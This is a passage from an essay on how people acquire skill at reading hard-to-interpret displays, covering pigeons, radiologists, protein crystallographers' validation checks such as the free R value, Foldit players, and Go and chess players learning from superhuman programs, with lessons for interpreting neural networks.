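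The pigeons had learned to rely partly on colour. The malignant samples tended to be darker and to have more contrast, so the researchers made a second set of images in a single hue, with brightness evened out, and trained four other pigeons on them. These birds learned the training images just as well but classified only about 70% of new ones correctly. When the researchers pooled the four birds' votes, the combined vote separated malignant from benign images almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85. By then the birds had trained on every image in the set, so the result shows that different pigeons make different mistakes, but not how well a flock would do on new tissue.

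Results on mammograms were more mixed. Another four pigeons learned to spot tiny calcium deposits that can accompany cancer, and over the last four days of testing they scored 72% on new images and 84% on familiar ones. Telling benign from malignant masses was much harder. After 80 days of training, two pigeons had reached about 80%, roughly what radiologists scored on these masses, and two had reached about 60%. But all four were at chance on new masses. They had memorised the training images, so anyone who saw only the best two pigeons' training scores would have wrongly concluded that they were learning to diagnose.

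The pigeons show that consistent feedback, without explanation, can build a visual skill that carries over to new cases if the images contain something the learner can pick up. They also show that feedback can produce a good score on familiar cases without building that skill. Testing on new cases is the only way to tell whether the learner has the skill, and it would be just as necessary for a person learning to label features.

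The pigeons sorted images into two groups that a pathologist had already chosen, which doesn't show that they understood anything about cancer. If the pathologist had swapped the labels, the birds would have learned the opposite just as easily. They could not have noticed that a slide came from the wrong organ, proposed a third category, or suggested another test. A researcher who asks what a neuron in an AI model does isn't given two answers to choose from. Much of the work is thinking of possible answers, and the pigeon study doesn't show how people learn to do that.

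### What the trained eye misses

In an early study, Garland found that radiologists misread about a third of the films that contained an abnormality, and Waite and colleagues say this rate has not improved in seven decades. In ordinary practice, where most films are normal, the error rate is around 4%. Most errors are failures to report something visible. Researchers use eye tracking to sort these missed lesions into those the reader never looked at, those the reader looked at too briefly to recognise, and those the reader examined and dismissed.

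Some of these errors are really disagreements. Garland judged his radiologists against a consensus of experts, which is still the normal standard when no better evidence exists. Studies in academic hospitals have found error rates from 13% to 90%, depending on the conditions and on what the researchers counted as an error. Standard vocabularies for reports can make disagreements easier to see, but they can't establish who is right.

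Training can also make radiologists miss things they are not looking for. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to find lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images. In the last scan, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so radiologists who had learned to pick out bright spots had also learned to overlook it.

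*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) reviews five such papers in radiology, including studies where the unexpected object was medically relevant, such as a large breast mass. The problem is therefore not limited to harmless objects like the gorilla, which radiologists could be right to ignore because they don't occur in lungs. Similarly, a researcher who has spent a year looking for one type of feature in networks may be the wrong person to spot a new type.

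The skill is also narrow. Nodine and colleagues found that radiologists were no better than laypeople at searching the crowded pictures in the *Where's Waldo?* children's books. Kelly and colleagues found that senior radiologists were no better than interns at locating hospitals on maps. Even within radiology, Waite and colleagues report only a moderate correlation between how well a radiologist screens mammograms for anything suspicious and how well the same person interprets an abnormality that someone has already found.

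A new type of display can require a new way of looking. In a CT scan, a nodule appears and disappears as the reader scrolls through the stack. Drew and colleagues found that some readers searched each image widely before moving on, while others kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through it. The scrollers found 60% of the nodules and the others 48%. The scrollers also had more experience, which may explain the difference, but when a later study taught residents one method or the other, the results again favoured scrolling. Interpretability researchers change their displays every few years, so they will probably have to relearn some of their skill each time.

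### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what the person is judging. The person must also have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

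A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions, because buildings give signs before they fall and a commander sees many fires. A trader's feeling about a share price has no valid cues to draw on, since any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it, so practice can't help. In other cases, the cues exist but the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

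The doctor had every reason to feel confident, so confidence cannot replace the two conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he understood each one. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure that he understood the candidates. People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can make them very confident. Readers of networks face the same problem. A feature's top snippets may all suggest one meaning, and the automatic label may agree, but if a language model wrote the label from those snippets, the agreement adds almost no evidence.

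Radiology meets both conditions best where doctors can check a reading by some other means. If a radiologist calls a breast mass suspicious, a doctor can take a sample and a pathologist can examine the cells. The pathologist also relies on a trained eye, but has much more direct evidence. Following patients over time can reveal even more. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists saw mammograms for half a second. Among films with no visible sign of cancer, they did better than chance at telling those of women who later developed cancer from those of women who stayed free of it for two years. A panel of experts could not have supplied the right answers, because those films all looked normal on the day of the scan. Researchers had to wait to see who developed cancer before they could tell that the radiologists were responding to a valid cue.

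Everyday practice gives radiologists much patchier feedback. Doctors biopsy what looks suspicious, so radiologists soon learn of false alarms. But a missed cancer may be found years later at a different hospital, and the radiologist who missed it may never hear of it. A radiologist who learns mainly from false alarms could become more cautious about flagging findings without getting better at seeing cancers. Radiologists who specialise in one part of the body are more accurate there than generalists, and Waite and colleagues suggest this is partly because they work closely with other specialists who promptly tell them how cases turned out.

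A training module for network readers would need a few hundred units whose function somebody had established without relying on the displays the trainees read, much as a biopsy establishes what a mass is independently of the image. The function of the hand-built curve neurons is known independently in this way, but they are probably tidier than most units a newcomer will meet in a real model. A reader who had trained only on tidy cases might do no better on the rest than the pigeons did on new masses.

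## Independent checks: how protein crystallographers learn to judge their readings

Protein crystallographers work out where the atoms in a protein sit. Like people who read neural networks, they look at a confusing display and judge what structure lies behind it, and a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Radiologists can check some of their readings against a biopsy, but crystallographers seldom have an easier way to see the molecule than crystallography itself. Since about 1990 they have developed checks that don't depend on the judgement of whoever made the reading.

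### Reading a density map

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds that share the same backbone and differ in their side chains. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. To find the shape, crystallographers grow a crystal containing many copies of the protein, fire X-rays at it from many angles and record the spots that the scattered rays make on a detector. No lens can focus X-rays into a picture, so a computer turns the spots into a three-dimensional map of electron density, whose peaks mark the approximate positions of atoms.

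The map is blurred. Crystallographers give its resolution in ångströms (one ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and smaller numbers mean finer detail. At 2 Å the density follows the chain from atom to atom, but by 5 or 6 Å a helix looks like a solid tube. Flexible parts of the protein leave only faint density, or none. Calculating the map also requires the phase of each scattered wave (how far through its cycle it is), which the detector doesn't record. Crystallographers estimate the phases from extra experiments or from a provisional model of the protein. If they use a model, the map tends to resemble it, including its mistakes.

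Someone then has to fit the chain into the density. The builder normally knows the order of the amino acids but not which part of the map each one belongs to. Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016), in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, asked two trained crystallographers how they had done it. The crystallographers first looked for big blobs that might be the bulkiest side chains. Once they had placed a run of four amino acids that started with two bulky ones, they worked outwards from it in both directions. A few times they found that they had been building the chain in the wrong direction. The hardest part was deciding whether to keep building where the density was very poor. At first they built through these regions, but when they realised how much they were guessing, they removed most of what they had built there.

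### A feel for molecules

The anthropologist Natasha Myers spent four years interviewing structural biologists and sitting in on their classes and lab meetings, mainly at one private university on the US east coast. *Modeling Proteins, Making Scientists* (Myers 2007) describes a professor, given the pseudonym Diane Griffin, who feels a badly built model in her own body. To show what happens when students bring her a model like this, Griffin bent one arm over her head, wrapped the other around herself and twisted her neck. She said that she felt the molecule's pain "because it just can't go like that". Then she pulled the misplaced arm back into line and relaxed.

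Students seem to acquire this sense by building structures themselves. Those who had finished one could show with their hands how its parts attracted each other and moved, while the others made only a few vague gestures, even for proteins they knew about. Griffin's adviser had made graduate students stack up a density map by hand on sheets of Plexiglas before they used computer graphics. Building a first structure can be unsettling. One student told Myers she was surprised that it was up to her where things went, and that she could make a mistake without anybody knowing.

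Griffin banned some automatic model-building software from her laboratory because she thought students who used it would miss the training. When she caught a student using it for part of a model, she made the student rebuild that part by hand, and the student found that the program had got it wrong.

Myers gives good evidence that crystallographers have such a feel and rely on it, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate. She did not count how often Griffin's discomfort pointed to a real error, and one mistake by one program doesn't establish that people make fewer. Still, there were what Kahneman and Klein would call valid cues for Griffin to learn, because bonds have preferred angles and two atoms can't occupy the same space. But a program can also measure bond angles and overlaps, and crystallographers soon had reason to want one that did.

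### Good fits to wrong models

In the late 1980s, two groups built models of the same small part of RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide. The group in Los Angeles traced the protein chain essentially backwards through the electron density map, while the group in Uppsala traced it correctly. Cases like this led Brändén and Jones to warn in *Between objectivity and subjectivity* (1990) that crystal structures may contain errors that are hard to identify, and that crystallographers themselves had to keep wrong structures out of the literature.

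At the time, crystallographers judged a model mainly by its R value:

$$R = \frac{\sum \left|\,F_{\text{obs}} - k\,F_{\text{calc}}\,\right|}{\sum F_{\text{obs}}}$$

Here F_obs is the measured strength of the wave behind each spot, F_calc is the strength the model predicts, and k puts the two on the same scale. Suppose three spots have measured strengths of 100, 60 and 40, and the model (after scaling) predicts 90, 70 and 45. The errors add up to 25 and the measurements to 200, so R is 0.125. A perfect fit would score 0. Kleywegt (2006) says in *Model versus experimental data* that crystallographers generally took an R below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially correct.

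But the software adjusts the model to fit these same spots, so anyone can push R down almost as far as they like by adding adjustable parameters, whether or not the chain is in the right place. Kleywegt and Jones demonstrated this by deliberately tracing a protein backwards and refining the result until its R value looked acceptable.

Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992), borrowing the idea of cross-validation from statistics. Before refinement begins, the crystallographer sets aside a small share of the spots as a test set, T. The software adjusts the model to fit the remaining spots only, and the free R value is the same formula applied to the test set:

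$$R_{\text{free}} = \frac{\sum_{T} \left|\,F_{\text{obs}} - k\,F_{\text{calc}}\,\right|}{\sum_{T} F_{\text{obs}}}$$

If two held-out spots in the example had measured strengths of 80 and 20 and the model predicted 50 and 40, the free R value would be 0.5, and the good fit to the other three spots would be weak evidence for the model. (A real dataset has thousands of spots.) Brünger later suggested caution about any model with a free R value above 0.40. A wide gap between the free R value and the R value for the fitted spots also suggests that the model has fitted noise. The method works well partly because every atom contributes to every spot, so a misplaced chain spoils predictions throughout the data, including those for the held-out spots.

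Kleywegt (2009) generalises the point in *On vital aid*. A strong check compares the model with information that was not used to build it. A check that uses only the information that went into the model is weak, because passing it shows only that the builder fitted the model competently.

Another strong check is the Ramachandran plot. The backbone can rotate around two bonds at each amino acid, and the plot shows one angle against the other. Most combinations strain the chain, so in good structures nearly all the points fall in a few regions. Richardson, Williams and colleagues found in *Model validation* (2018) that, in carefully filtered reference data, only about one point in 5,000 for ordinary amino acids fell in the outer 60% of the plot. A few outliers are real and often matter to how the protein works, so a person still has to look at each one.

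Richardson's group also wrote MolProbity, a program that adds the hydrogen atoms (which X-rays barely reveal) and counts clashes, the places where atoms would then overlap. A fold that makes Griffin wince would probably have many clashes. Among newly deposited structures of middling resolution, the average fell from 11 clashes per 1,000 atoms in 2002 to about four by the time the group wrote. The models improved, but by then the programs people used to build them were running the same check, so we can't tell from the trend whether anyone's eye had improved.

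### Errors that the checks miss

The R values describe a whole structure, so a model can have excellent values and still be wrong in the one spot that matters. Rupp (2010), in *Scientific inquiry, inference and critical reasoning in the macromolecular crystallography curriculum*, discusses a structure published in 2000 that supposedly showed a botulinum toxin bound to a piece, 41 amino acids long, of the nerve protein it cuts. The researchers had dipped finished crystals in a solution of the piece for about five seconds, which is too short for a molecule of that size to diffuse across the width of the crystal, even in pure water. Rupp and a colleague published an objection in 2001, and the paper was retracted in 2009.

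Rupp thinks almost all the spectacular blunders came from wanting to confirm an idea. Binding sites collect whatever is in the solution, and the builder may be tempted to place the hoped-for molecule in the resulting smudge of density. Dauter, Weiss and colleagues write in a 2013 editorial, *Expectation bias and information content*, that software can often handle the well-behaved parts of a protein, but the regions that need an experienced eye are often the most important for the biology.

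Independent checks also require access to the experimental data. In 2006 Geoffrey Chang's laboratory in California retracted five papers on proteins that pump substances out of cells, after finding that a homemade program inherited from another laboratory had swapped two columns of data. Myers recounts that biochemists had suspected from the start that the first structure was wrong, because it conflicted with their experiments, but some had trouble getting their own results published. Kleywegt points out that Chang's group had deposited the experimental data for only one of the five structures, so other crystallographers could not easily have challenged the rest. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, began requiring these data in February 2008.

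*Estimation of the quality of refined protein crystal structures* (2015) confirms that people can manipulate even the free R value to make a model look better. Richardson and colleagues therefore recommend using as many different checks as possible, since it is harder to cheat on all of them at once.

### Three builders and a sharper map

Such checks also let crystallographers study the people building the models. Mowbray, Helgstrand and colleagues (1999) report that three investigators with different amounts of experience each built a model of the bacterial enzyme ribokinase from data at 2.6 Å. After repeated rebuilding and refinement, the three models had essentially converged, though each had its own pattern of remaining errors. The team could identify these errors because it later refined the same structure at 1.8 Å, which gave enough detail to serve as a reference.

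This gives some hope that trained readers will agree for good reasons, because the builders agreed with one another and, for the most part, with better evidence they didn't have when they started. Their mistakes differed, so comparing the models could have exposed some of the mistakes even without the sharper data, just as pooling the pigeons' votes cancelled some of their errors. But we can't learn much about the value of experience from three people and one protein. The rounds of checking may also have removed differences that were obvious in the first drafts.

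### Gamers against crystallographers

Horowitz and colleagues ran a larger contest using Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins for points. The score came from Rosetta, a set of formulas that estimates how physically plausible a shape is. When the researchers first added density maps to the game, the players ignored them, because their usual strategies still won the most points. The researchers then also awarded points for fitting the map, and players began to build accurate models into several experimental maps.

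For the contest, the researchers chose a yeast protein whose sequence didn't resemble that of any known structure. The data had a resolution of 1.9 Å. Five groups took part:

- 469 Foldit players, 54% of whom had tried earlier density puzzles
- two trained crystallographers
- 61 undergraduates with no experience of model building, who had a lecture, two laboratory sessions and regular help
- Phenix Autosolve, an automatic model-building program
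- MR-Rosetta, a program that rebuilt Autosolve's model using Rosetta

All the human competitors received the map, the sequence and a prediction of which stretches would form helices and strands. The students and crystallographers worked alone in Coot, a standard model-building program. The best Foldit model came from a team in which one player made most of the moves and others refined the details.

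The players were at a disadvantage at first because Foldit made them include the whole chain, while the other competitors could leave out parts with poor density. Atoms placed in those parts disagree with the data and raise the free R value. So the researchers cut the Foldit models down to the amino acids that the better crystallographer had included, and refined them again. The best Foldit model was then better than everyone else's, with a marginally better free R value than the crystallographers' models, no Ramachandran outliers, and the fewest clashes. Both automatic programs did worse than the best human builders.

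The pruning was a reasonable way to correct for a limitation of the game, but it meant the winning model included an expert's judgement about where the evidence ran out. The crystallographers had found that judgement the hardest part of the task, and the contest never tested whether the players could make it. The winning team also took about 23 days, while the crystallographers spent roughly 8 and 14 hours. The researchers compared the best of some 900,000 submitted models with the better of the crystallographers' two.

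A follow-up by Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave Foldit players 58 poor-quality published structures to work on. Each puzzle ran for a week and attracted about 80,000 solutions on average. The researchers ran both the original model and the best Foldit solution through PDB-REDO, a system that automatically refines and partly rebuilds published structures. Starting from the Foldit solution rather than the original model gave better overall quality, as measured by MolProbity, in 43 of the 58 cases. The free R value changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and getting worse in four.

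MolProbity's measures of clashes and awkward angles overlap heavily with what the Foldit score rewards, so the players improved most on roughly what they were playing for. The free R result is more sobering because the researchers had used free R to pick each winner from up to 100 candidates, which should have favoured Foldit. The better geometry still matters, because a model that fits the data equally well with fewer impossible contacts is probably closer to the true structure.

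### Quick learners or a good score?

One explanation for these results is that people can learn to read density maps quickly. The best evidence is an earlier class that Horowitz and colleagues describe, in which 57 undergraduates built a different protein in Coot, without Foldit's score and without knowing the sequence. About 10% improved on the published model. But the instructors had given them a finished, high-resolution map and told them where the chain began, so experts had already done much of the hard work. The class suggests that people can learn to build into a clear map within a few weeks, but reading a poor map takes more skill.

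The other explanation is that the software already contained much of the expertise. Rosetta encodes how real proteins pack and bend, including statistics from known structures, while Coot mostly enforces local geometry. Horowitz and colleagues themselves give this as part of the reason for the players' win, and suggest that professionals might benefit from the same scoring. In the later study, some of the winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools. The episode of the ignored maps points the same way, since showing players the evidence changed little until the score rewarded them for using it. (They may have been able to read the maps all along and had no reason to bother.)

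The score alone can't explain why the players won, because MR-Rosetta also used Rosetta and lost. The players must have contributed something, perhaps a wider search or a better sense of which half-finished models were worth pursuing. But MR-Rosetta made only ten attempts, so we can't tell from the contest how much of that was skill and how much was persistence. A clean test would give the same group of novices the same maps but show the score to only some of them.

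The scoring probably explains more of the players' success than fast learning does. People still have to make judgments that the players never faced, such as whether the density is too faint to support any model, or whether a smudge is really the hoped-for drug. They also have to interpret blurred maps, which Karmali, Blundell and Furnham (2009), in *Model-building strategies for low-resolution X-ray crystallographic data*, call challenging even for the most experienced crystallographers. The contest map was fairly sharp, so the players' success is weak evidence of how novices would do on blurred ones.

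Crystallography has plainly accumulated something. A student today starts with better software, better checks and a large archive of solved structures, and will probably produce a cleaner model than an expert could have in 1985. Much of that progress is in the instruments, though, and Myers describes a cost. Griffin's generation wrote its own programs and knew where errors crept in, while students now work on the surface of finished packages and can't easily see what goes on underneath. Chang's laboratory found out what can happen when people inherit a tool without inheriting the understanding behind it. (AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, has since taken this shift much further.)

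### A free R value for interpretability

Researchers who read networks could copy the basic design. One person sees half of the text snippets on which a feature fires and writes an explanation. Using only that explanation, another person predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each snippet in the other half. The error in those predictions would be roughly equivalent to the free R value. By Kleywegt's standard, checking the explanation against the snippets it was based on is a weak test, and this would be a stronger one.

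A test on held-out snippets would still be easier to pass with a wrong explanation than the crystallographers' test on held-out spots. A held-out spot tests the whole protein model because every atom affects it, but held-out snippets come from the same collection as the ones used to form the explanation, and share their coincidences. Someone who had mistaken InceptionV1's curve detector for a clock detector might have scored quite well on held-out photographs, since those would have contained clocks too. So the test should also include inputs made to break the explanation, like the drawn shapes in *Curve Detectors*, and changes to the AI model itself.

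The score could be misleading for rare features. If a feature is active on one token in 2,000, an "explanation" that it never fires would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so a useful test would have to include plenty of cases where the feature is active. Even then, an explanation could score well on average but be wrong about the few inputs that matter most, just as a protein model with a good R value can include a molecule in a binding site that isn't actually there.

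Interpretability has no obvious equivalent of the Ramachandran plot yet. Crystallographers can call a shape suspicious because they have thousands of trustworthy structures to compare it with, and because atoms can't overlap. Interpretability has far fewer confirmed readings. Until it has more, a researcher who says that an explanation can't be right will have little to support that judgment.

Researchers could start reporting held-out scores well before then, and deposit their data so that others can repeat the test. They would need to keep some of the tests out of training, or newcomers might learn to optimize for the score, as the Foldit players did. If they did this for several years, using comparable features and recording which tools each reader used, they would begin to see whether newer researchers read networks better than their teachers did.

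## Learning from a stronger machine: chess and Go players

Unlike crystallographers and interpretability researchers, chess and Go players can study with a program that is far better than they are at their task and can evaluate any move. They also keep complete records of their games, so researchers can measure whether studying with such a program improves how people later play without it.

Players can learn from a program like this in three ways. They can copy its moves, study its games and try to infer the principles behind them, or learn concepts that researchers have extracted from its internals. Only the third way uses the internals, and even then the players in the main experiment saw positions and moves, not activations.

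### From sparring partner to examiner

Companies began selling chess computers in 1977, but Soviet players had little access to them until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used such differences in access to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access to a computer improved people's results, apparently because good human training partners were scarce. The machines were still weaker than the best players, and only people weaker than the machines benefited. The study also found that people who trained with computers didn't learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because computers don't make them.

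Go players got a strong program much later. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The public could not use AlphaGo, but in February 2017 an update to a program called Leela gave everyone access to superhuman play. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined professional games from 2015 to 2019, concentrating on the first 30 moves. They used a later program, Leela Zero, to calculate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's preferred move. Before the Leela update, the average loss was 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards it fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a match, so the players themselves had improved.

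Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, said that professionals used to replay a game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. He called those discussions "almost meaningless" now that a program could show that a move had cut the chance of winning from 60% to 40%. Such programs give the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition. Go players had mostly lacked it, because the result of a long game is weak evidence of whether the eighth move was any good, and they had relied partly on authority. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that the move vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

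In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used another program, KataGo, to evaluate 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Move quality improved very little over the first 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

During that long flat stretch, professional Go had full-time players, books, teachers and joint reviews of games, yet by this measure each generation handled the early game about as well as the one before. Players may have improved at the later parts of the game, which the measure leaves out. But it seems that a profession can teach and practise for decades without building up much skill if its members can't tell good moves from slightly worse ones.

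The evidence that the programs caused the jump is fairly strong. Choi and colleagues had no group of professionals who never used the programs, so they compared players under 27 with older players, who had probably used them less. The younger players improved more. Crazy Stone, a weaker program released in 2015, had produced no visible improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study with the best comparison. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

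Since programs also did the scoring, a player who had merely picked up a program's quirks would look better too. Results against other people provide a separate check. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones before Leela's release and 58.5% afterwards. (When Choi and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the gain was 2.4 percentage points.)

### Memorised openings or better judgement?

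The improvement was largest at the start of the game, where memory helps most. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but 0.050 over the first 180, so about two-thirds of the total extra gain over those 180 moves came in the first 30. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also reports that players narrowed the gap with AI in the first 50 moves, but not noticeably in moves 51 to 140.

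Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They set aside the roughly 40% of professional moves that matched KataGo's first choice and found that the other 60% had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the right replies. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

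These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players repeat long sequences from the start of the game, but they are less effective at ruling out subtler kinds. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board and can play one correctly in a game that is otherwise new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or another program's first choice. The players probably learned many good early patterns and some judgement about when to use them. That is real skill, much like a radiologist's, but it didn't carry over well to the middle of the game.

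The players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues recorded the point at which each game first departed from every earlier one, and found that this happened sooner after the new programs arrived. New moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, but the difference fell to about 0.09. The change looks less dramatic in Beheim's longer history, which covers 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. There, the arrival of AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves, and variety has recently declined. Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, so both findings could be right if players now branch off sooner from a narrower set of beginnings.

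### Principles from AlphaZero's games

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. DeepMind released ten of its chess games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. For their book *Game Changer* (2019), the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied many more of its games, looking for habits a human could adopt. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), the patterns Sadler and Regan picked out by hand include advancing the pawns on the edges of the board.

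A principle like this is more useful than a single move, because players can apply it in positions AlphaZero never reached. They can also misapply it, since the conditions that led AlphaZero to push the pawn in one position may be absent in the next. People who study games by eye also tend to notice patterns that resemble ideas they already have.

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that under AlphaZero's influence he had become "a very different player in terms of style". It is harder to show that anyone became stronger. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021. The quality of play rose steadily throughout, and the new neural-network programs had no significant effect on the best players. The data end only two years after *Game Changer* came out, so there may not have been enough time for an effect to appear. Chess players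 had also been training with programs stronger than any human since the early 2000s, so they already had the kind of feedback that Go players got only in 2017.

Seeing a few of a program's games wasn't enough for Go players either. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* reports little change in their play between AlphaGo's debut and the release of open-source programs, and credits the later improvement to seeing the AI's "reasoning process". Players could see only the chances of winning and likely continuations for any position they chose. They also had far more examples than AlphaGo's match had given them, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

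### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked inside the program for ideas that chess players already use. For each idea, such as the total value of one side's pieces, they calculated a score in a large set of positions and fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict that score from AlphaZero's activations. The probes predicted many human concepts accurately. The researchers also repeated this at different stages of training to see when each concept appeared. According to the news site The Decoder, the value of the pieces came first, followed by a burst of basic opening knowledge.

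A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but AlphaZero may not use it to choose a move. Researchers can also only probe for concepts they have already specified, so they will miss anything that chess players have never thought of, which may be a good deal. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed another chess network of grandmaster strength. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones.

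### Concepts missing from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that they could not specify in advance. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, presumably because the stronger version had learned something late in training.

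AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and settling on the most promising line of play. The researchers compared its activations along that line with its activations along lines that it had explored and rated lower. They looked for a direction in the activations, v, that separates the two:

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

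Here z⁺ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ for those t moves into a rejected one. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose that at one step the preferred line has activations (3, 1, 2) and the rejected line has (1, 1, 4). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected line, so it meets the condition with a single nonzero entry. (A direction made up entirely of zeros would also meet it, so in practice the preferred line has to win by some margin.)

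A real layer can have thousands of activations, and v must satisfy the inequality at every step and against several rejected lines. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, which means that a solution no small change can improve is also the best overall. A computer can therefore solve it reliably, without anyone having to look at the activations and recognise anything.

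Many of the directions found this way apply to only one position or represent something chess players already know. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker AlphaZero as a student. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it met the same conditions, trained the student to imitate the final AlphaZero's choices on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Before training, the student had to agree with the final AlphaZero on fewer than a fifth of the positions, so that it had something to learn. They also compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

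To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones. A concept that passes the test fits AlphaZero's games better than the grandmasters' games, but it may not be new to a grandmaster.

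In a puzzle for one of these concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept, and people may need new words for such ideas.

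### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster had a different set of three or four. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged to which concept. Schut and colleagues gave the scores as percentages in their 2023 preprint, but the counts in the journal version show how small the experiment was.

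| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

The fourth grandmaster's 44% corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles, but the journal version lists 15 puzzles, which makes it 47%. Either way, the grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51.

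Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With eight concepts up, two down and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure implies.

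It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Unlike the AI students, they had no comparison group trained on random positions, so the puzzles may simply have prompted them to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who search for such moves all the time. Their results with the AI students make it more plausible, because training on one concept's puzzles also improved a student's choices in random positions, and did so more than training on random positions. The puzzles evidently taught the students to play more like AlphaZero in general, so the grandmasters could have benefited without grasping any particular concept.

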